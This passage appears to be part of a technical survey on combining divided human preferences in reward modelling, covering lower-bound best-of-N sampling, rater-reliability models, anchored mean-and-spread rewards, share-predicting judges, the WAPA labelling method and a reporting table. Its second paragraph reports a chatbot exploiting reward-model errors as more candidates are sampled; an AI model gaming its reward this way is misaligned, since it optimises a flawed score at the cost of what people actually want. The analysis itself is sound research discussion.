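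The test used 805 prompts with up to 128 candidate replies each, and another reward model scored the results. It compared four versions of best-of-N sampling with and without the lower bound, each at five numbers of candidates. Using the lower bound gave a better average result in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For the simplest version, the improvement was between 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The 20 comparisons share the same prompts, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate experiments would.

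Using the lower bound did not stop the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward model. When the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the judge's average score fell from 295 to 244 with ordinary scores and from 300 to 250 with lower bounds. The intervals are calculated as if the model has the right form and lacks only data, so they don't account for errors that come from the form itself.

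### A minority that looks unreliable

Like models with one reliability parameter per rater, this method assumes a single shared score, so it can only treat dissenters as unreliable. It also allows negative reliabilities. Suppose 70 percent of raters like humor, 30 percent dislike it just as strongly, and age perfectly separates the two groups. The model can fit every vote with a score that rewards humor, a reliability of 1 for the majority and a reliability of −1 for the minority. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a reliability of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior", but the minority raters in this example are perfectly consistent.

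This mistake does not show up in the interval. If humor is worth one point to a 70% majority and minus one point to the other 30%, its average value is 0.4. But the model estimates that average at 1, and more data only narrows the interval around 1.

The same votes also fit the reverse description, in which humor lowers the score, the minority has a reliability of 1 and the majority has a reliability of −1. Which description the model uses depends on a technical convention, the choice of which attribute gets the fixed weight. If that attribute marks the minority, the model treats the majority as unreliable and the minority's taste as the true reward.

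The PRISM results are hard to interpret. Raters aged 55 to 64 have an estimated reliability 0.28 higher than the baseline age group. They may judge more carefully, or their tastes may be closer to the shared score. Comparing how often people in each age group repeat their own choices would help separate these explanations.

### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Reward models that output a range of scores, such as the ones Siththaranjan and colleagues trained, can describe people's opinions of each answer by a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. If opinions follow a normal distribution, answer A beats answer B with probability

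$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. Pairwise votes alone can't determine both quantities. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data can't show whether people's opinions vary a little or a lot.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two "anchors", fixed levels of quality that each answer may or may not reach. Suppose raters say whether an answer is at least acceptable, and whether it is excellent. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the two levels, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the shares of people who say yes, converted to positions on the normal curve. The answer's spread and mean are then

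$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the "acceptable" level is 0 and the "excellent" level is 1. If 98 percent of people find a bland answer at least acceptable and 2 percent find it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.25. If 60 percent find a divisive answer at least acceptable and 40 percent find it excellent, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 2. The two answers would split the vote evenly in a direct comparison, so the anchor questions are needed to find out that 40 percent of people find the divisive one unacceptable.

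Fang and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref, a dataset with several votes per comparison. The anchors improved predictions on the RewardBench test. A Bradley-Terry model chose the better answer 71.7 percent of the time, a mean-and-spread model without anchors 73.2 percent, and the anchored versions 78 to 82 percent. The advantage was smaller or absent on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, where the Bradley-Terry model was right 59.3 percent of the time and one of the anchored versions 58.2 percent.

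However, the anchor labels came from another reward model or AI judges, not from people. Each answer received one overall score, and the researchers recorded whether it passed the two levels. These labels don't measure how many people would accept the answer. Part of the improvement may come from adding a stronger model's judgments to the training data.

Fang and colleagues also got better results by choosing replies that scored high at a low percentile of their score distribution. At the tenth percentile, the bland answer scores about 0.2 and the divisive one about −2. This rule resembles Liu, Lu and Sun's lower bound, but it penalizes disagreement rather than missing votes, so more data would not shrink the penalty. In the mourning example, it could reject religious consolation because people disagree about it, even where a particular user wants it.

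### Judges that predict the split

For some purposes, a developer only needs to know what share of people prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state this share instead of naming a winner. When the data contain only one vote per comparison, they reward the judge with

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability that answer B is better, and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of people prefer B, a judge that always answers 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that always answers 1 earns 0.70. The true share earns the most, so single votes are enough to teach the judge about a split.

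Tests used 1,000 comparisons with ten labels each. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the typical error in the predicted share was 28 points after this training, compared with 33 for the best prompting method. Simply rescaling the untrained judge's probabilities reduced it to 29. Ten labels measure the true share only roughly, which accounts for at most 16 points of error. If that error is independent of the judge's own, the trained judge was still typically off by more than 20 points.

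Li and colleagues also found that 50,000 comparisons with one label each produced a better judge than 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. This suggests that spreading votes over many prompts works better for training a judge, whereas the evaluations Pandita and Homan simulated often needed many raters per item. But the two judges learned by different methods, so the difference may not come from the labels alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced all the labels while playing various characters, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can learn how real people split.

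The stated share also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A judge trained without any votes on a topic may output 50 percent with the same apparent confidence as one trained on thousands.

### Where to spend human labels

If human votes are expensive, a developer can ask people about some comparisons and have an AI model predict the rest. Developers commonly choose the comparisons that are most informative about a single shared score. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, the information a comparison contributes is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that answer A wins. A comparison with even odds therefore counts about five times as much as one that A wins 95 percent of the time, if the answers' features differ by the same amount in both. When raters are divided, a developer following this rule can spend the budget on comparisons that will stay evenly split however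 many people vote.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose dividing the budget by whose preferences the AI model predicts badly. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with a set of personas, each a written profile of a person. A small AI model predicts every persona's choices. The quality of the training data for persona $i$, written $U_i$, is 1 minus the average squared error of these predictions, and a comparison with a human label counts as having no error. WAPA then tries to maximize

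$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ lets the developer favor a group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The exponent $\rho$ (here not a correlation) controls how much extra priority goes to people whom the AI model predicts badly. At $\rho = 1$, only the weighted average matters, and very negative values approach the max-min rule. In the main experiment, where $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the same reduction in error counts 2.5 times as much for a persona with a quality of 0.7 as for one with 0.9.

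The developer doesn't know the errors before collecting labels, so WAPA estimates them by comparing the small model's predictions with those of three other models. It repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain and updates that persona's quality. Ding and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best set of comparisons, given the estimates.

To test WAPA, researchers trained a language model on the combined labels and measured how well it predicted choices on new comparisons. With human labels on 20 percent of comparisons, WAPA closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true ones. The best competing method closed 50 to 59 percent. The full gap was small, since WAPA's lead over that method was only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

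The "human" labels in this test came from a dataset of synthetic personas and preferences, and the researchers revealed them only for the comparisons WAPA selected. In a small check with people, 13 raters ranked replies to 96 selected prompts by how well they suited a given persona. WAPA's average rank of 2.30 was close to the 2.31 from using every true label and better than the 2.75 from choosing comparisons at random. The raters were judging what an imaginary person would want, so this doesn't show that real members of a group would be more satisfied.

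The choice of priorities changed the training data much more than the trained model. At $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a group with a tenth of the personas gave it over a third of the budget and raised the quality of its data by 9 to 10 points. But in the two collections where the researchers trained models under four priorities, each average result for familiar personas varied by at most 0.13 points. Giving a minority more labels may therefore do little for it if everyone shares one model, though the effect could be different for real groups with sharper disagreements.

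Choosing comparisons this way also makes the human votes unrepresentative. Weighting can't fully correct this, because WAPA gives some comparisons no chance of selection. A developer who also wants to estimate what the population prefers should set aside part of the budget for randomly chosen people and comparisons.

### What to report

A report on combined feedback should let readers distinguish disagreement among raters from a shortage of data. The table applies this to the mourning example, using an invented survey of 1,000 people who each make two similar comparisons.

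| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population and recruitment | Adults in one country, sampled at random; 30 percent took part |
| Raters and comparisons | 1,000 raters, two comparisons each |
| Source of the votes | All human; no AI labels |
| Agreement | Same person twice: 73%; two different people: 53% |
| Effective sample size | About 1,400 of 2,000 comparisons |
| Preference for the practical reply | 62%, plus or minus 2.5 points |
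| Smallest group's preference for it | 5%, plus or minus 3 points, from 100 raters |
| Combining rule | One Bradley-Terry score, with $\tau = 0.1$ |
| Resulting behavior | Practical reply in 99% of conversations |

If the developer weights the votes, the effective sample size should also reflect the weights. If raters could call both replies acceptable, the report should also include the figures for that answer. The margins of error don't account for the 70 percent of people who declined to take part, or for the choice of combining rule.
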